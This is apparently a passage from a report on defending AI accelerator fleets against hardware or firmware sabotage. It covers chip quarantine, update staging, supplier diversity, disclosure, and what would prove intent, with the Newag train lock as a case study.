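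Removing a few machines is much less disruptive. When a group of TPUs failed during the training described in *Gemini 2.5*, the run lost tens of seconds while Google's software reorganised the job, then continued at about 97 percent of normal speed. To save time, ByteDance sometimes removes more machines than necessary. In one case it removed six that might have caused a hang, and several days of testing then showed that two were faulty. A compromise is to give suspect chips work that the operator can check or do without.

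Software can also decide which chips to remove. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) proposes a checker that identifies the chip and the exact value behind each error, so that a fleet manager can quarantine chips with unusually high error rates. According to the paper, automatic action is safe only if false alarms are rare or harmless. An attacker who could cause false alarms could use the operator's own software as a kill switch. Limiting how many machines the software may remove in an hour would reduce this risk.

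Whether to freeze updates depends on which route of attack the operator suspects. If the failures began after an official release, installing more releases from the same source could make things worse, and a new version might also erase the evidence. If an intruder may have used a known flaw, delaying the patch leaves the machines exposed to it. The operator can usually guard against both risks by cutting off the management network, saving copies of the current firmware, and patching a small group first. It should not combine a patch with another change. ByteDance saves time by holding non-urgent software changes until the next failure, for up to 24 hours, but an investigator who did this could not tell whether the change or the restart had ended the fault.

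The vendor is usually the first outsider the operator should tell, since it has the design files and sees other customers' failures. If the vendor is a suspect, the operator should give copies of the evidence to the national cybersecurity agency before telling the vendor. The operator should also tell other owners of the same chip early, because they may have the missing data. In the Atom case, Windows Central's *Flaw in some Intel Atom chips has reportedly been bricking products* relayed an anonymous source's claim that engineers had noticed a jump in returns about 18 months before the cause became public. Most of the manufacturers that ServeTheHome contacted cited confidentiality agreements and would not discuss the flaw.

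Going public has legal risks. The investigators of the Newag trains informed the Polish government, security authorities and police (Rollingstock World, *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case*). Newag later sued the investigators and the repair workshop for copyright infringement, seeking about €1.4 million (rysiek, 2024, *Newag admits*). Operators would benefit from a purchase contract that gives them the right to examine firmware and chips.

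### Limiting how much one trigger can reach

An operator that buys half its accelerators from each of two suppliers should lose at most half of them to one trigger, provided the two products have no compromised part in common. That condition can easily fail. Some Cisco routers, Juniper switches and Synology storage devices used the same Intel chip, the Atom C2000, so a company that bought from all three could still have depended on one part. TSMC makes the main data-centre GPUs of both NVIDIA and AMD in Taiwan, and servers from different brands may run the same BMC firmware from AMI. Buyers therefore need to ask which parts and factories their suppliers share.

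Needing separate spares is a minor drawback of a mixed fleet. ByteDance keeps enough spare machines to cover the failures on 99 days out of 100. By that standard, at Meta's recent rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, a uniform fleet of 2,500 servers would need 12 spares if each repair took a day. The same fleet split evenly between two chip designs would need seven spares for each, or two more in total. The larger drawbacks are adapting software to a second chip, losing volume discounts, and splitting up jobs that would otherwise use the whole fleet. A mixed fleet also gives the operator a second chip design on which to check suspicious results.

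Staggered updates cost less money but take more time. Suppose the operator installs each release on 5 percent of the fleet a week. If a payload fires 60 days after installation, the first 5 percent fail on day 60, and the operator has a week to remove the release from the next group before it fails too. If the payload instead fires on a fixed date that falls on day 60, it stops 45 percent of the fleet at once. Staggering would also delay security fixes. When CISA listed the AMI flaw as exploited, 106 days after the patch, a fifth of this fleet would still have been unpatched. Urgent fixes need a faster schedule, but an attacker who controls the update channel can label a malicious release urgent to get it onto that schedule.

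Blocking outside signals means allowing the servers and their BMCs to communicate only with approved addresses. This stops most command triggers, but not counters or patterns hidden in a model that staff import themselves. It also interferes with remote repairs and licence servers. Neoclouds outside the United States can't block everything because NVIDIA now requires them to report through Fleet Intelligence.

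### What would prove intent

An operator can quarantine chips on suspicion alone, but to accuse someone of sabotage it needs evidence that a mistake would be very unlikely to produce. A precisely timed failure is not enough, because mistakes have caused such failures in HPE's drives, AMD's processors and NVIDIA's B300 servers.

Railtarget reports that in the Newag case, the software that locked trains at competitors' workshops contained the coordinates of Polish rail workshops. A programmer might easily make a counter too short by accident, but is most unlikely to enter the locations of competitors' workshops that way. Newag attributed the stoppages to a safety system, but that system appeared nowhere in 20,000 pages of documentation. The investigators later examined 29 trains belonging to ten operators, so the case did not rest on a single train.

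Newag also had a possible motive, since it had bid for the maintenance contract and lost it to the workshop where the trains stopped, as jonworth.eu's *NEWAG's digital sabotage of Koleje Dolnośląskie (Dolny Śląsk) trains* points out. Newag replies that maintenance brings in only about 5 percent of its revenue and that it had no physical access to the trains after delivery. The coordinates are strong evidence that somebody wrote the lock on purpose, but they do not show who.

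Careful handling of the evidence mattered too. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* reported that Newag had demanded that operators withdraw the repaired trains because they had been "hacked". In its lawsuit, however, Newag accepted that the investigators had not modified the software. Investigators of an accelerator should also be able to show that they did not modify it, using untouched copies of the firmware, a record of everyone who handled each chip, and a second laboratory that can trigger the payload on demand.

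In silicon, the best evidence of sabotage would be a working circuit that is missing from the design files, recognises one long pattern and then stops the chip. Wear and manufacturing defects damage circuits but do not add working ones. Its absence from the files would also suggest that someone added it after the design was finished. If the circuit is in the files, the vendor's records may show who added it and whether it was a test feature that engineers forgot to remove. Subtler changes might never provide such strong evidence. Two swapped cells could be a design error, and layout software might have chosen the wiring of a fast-ageing adder for ordinary reasons.
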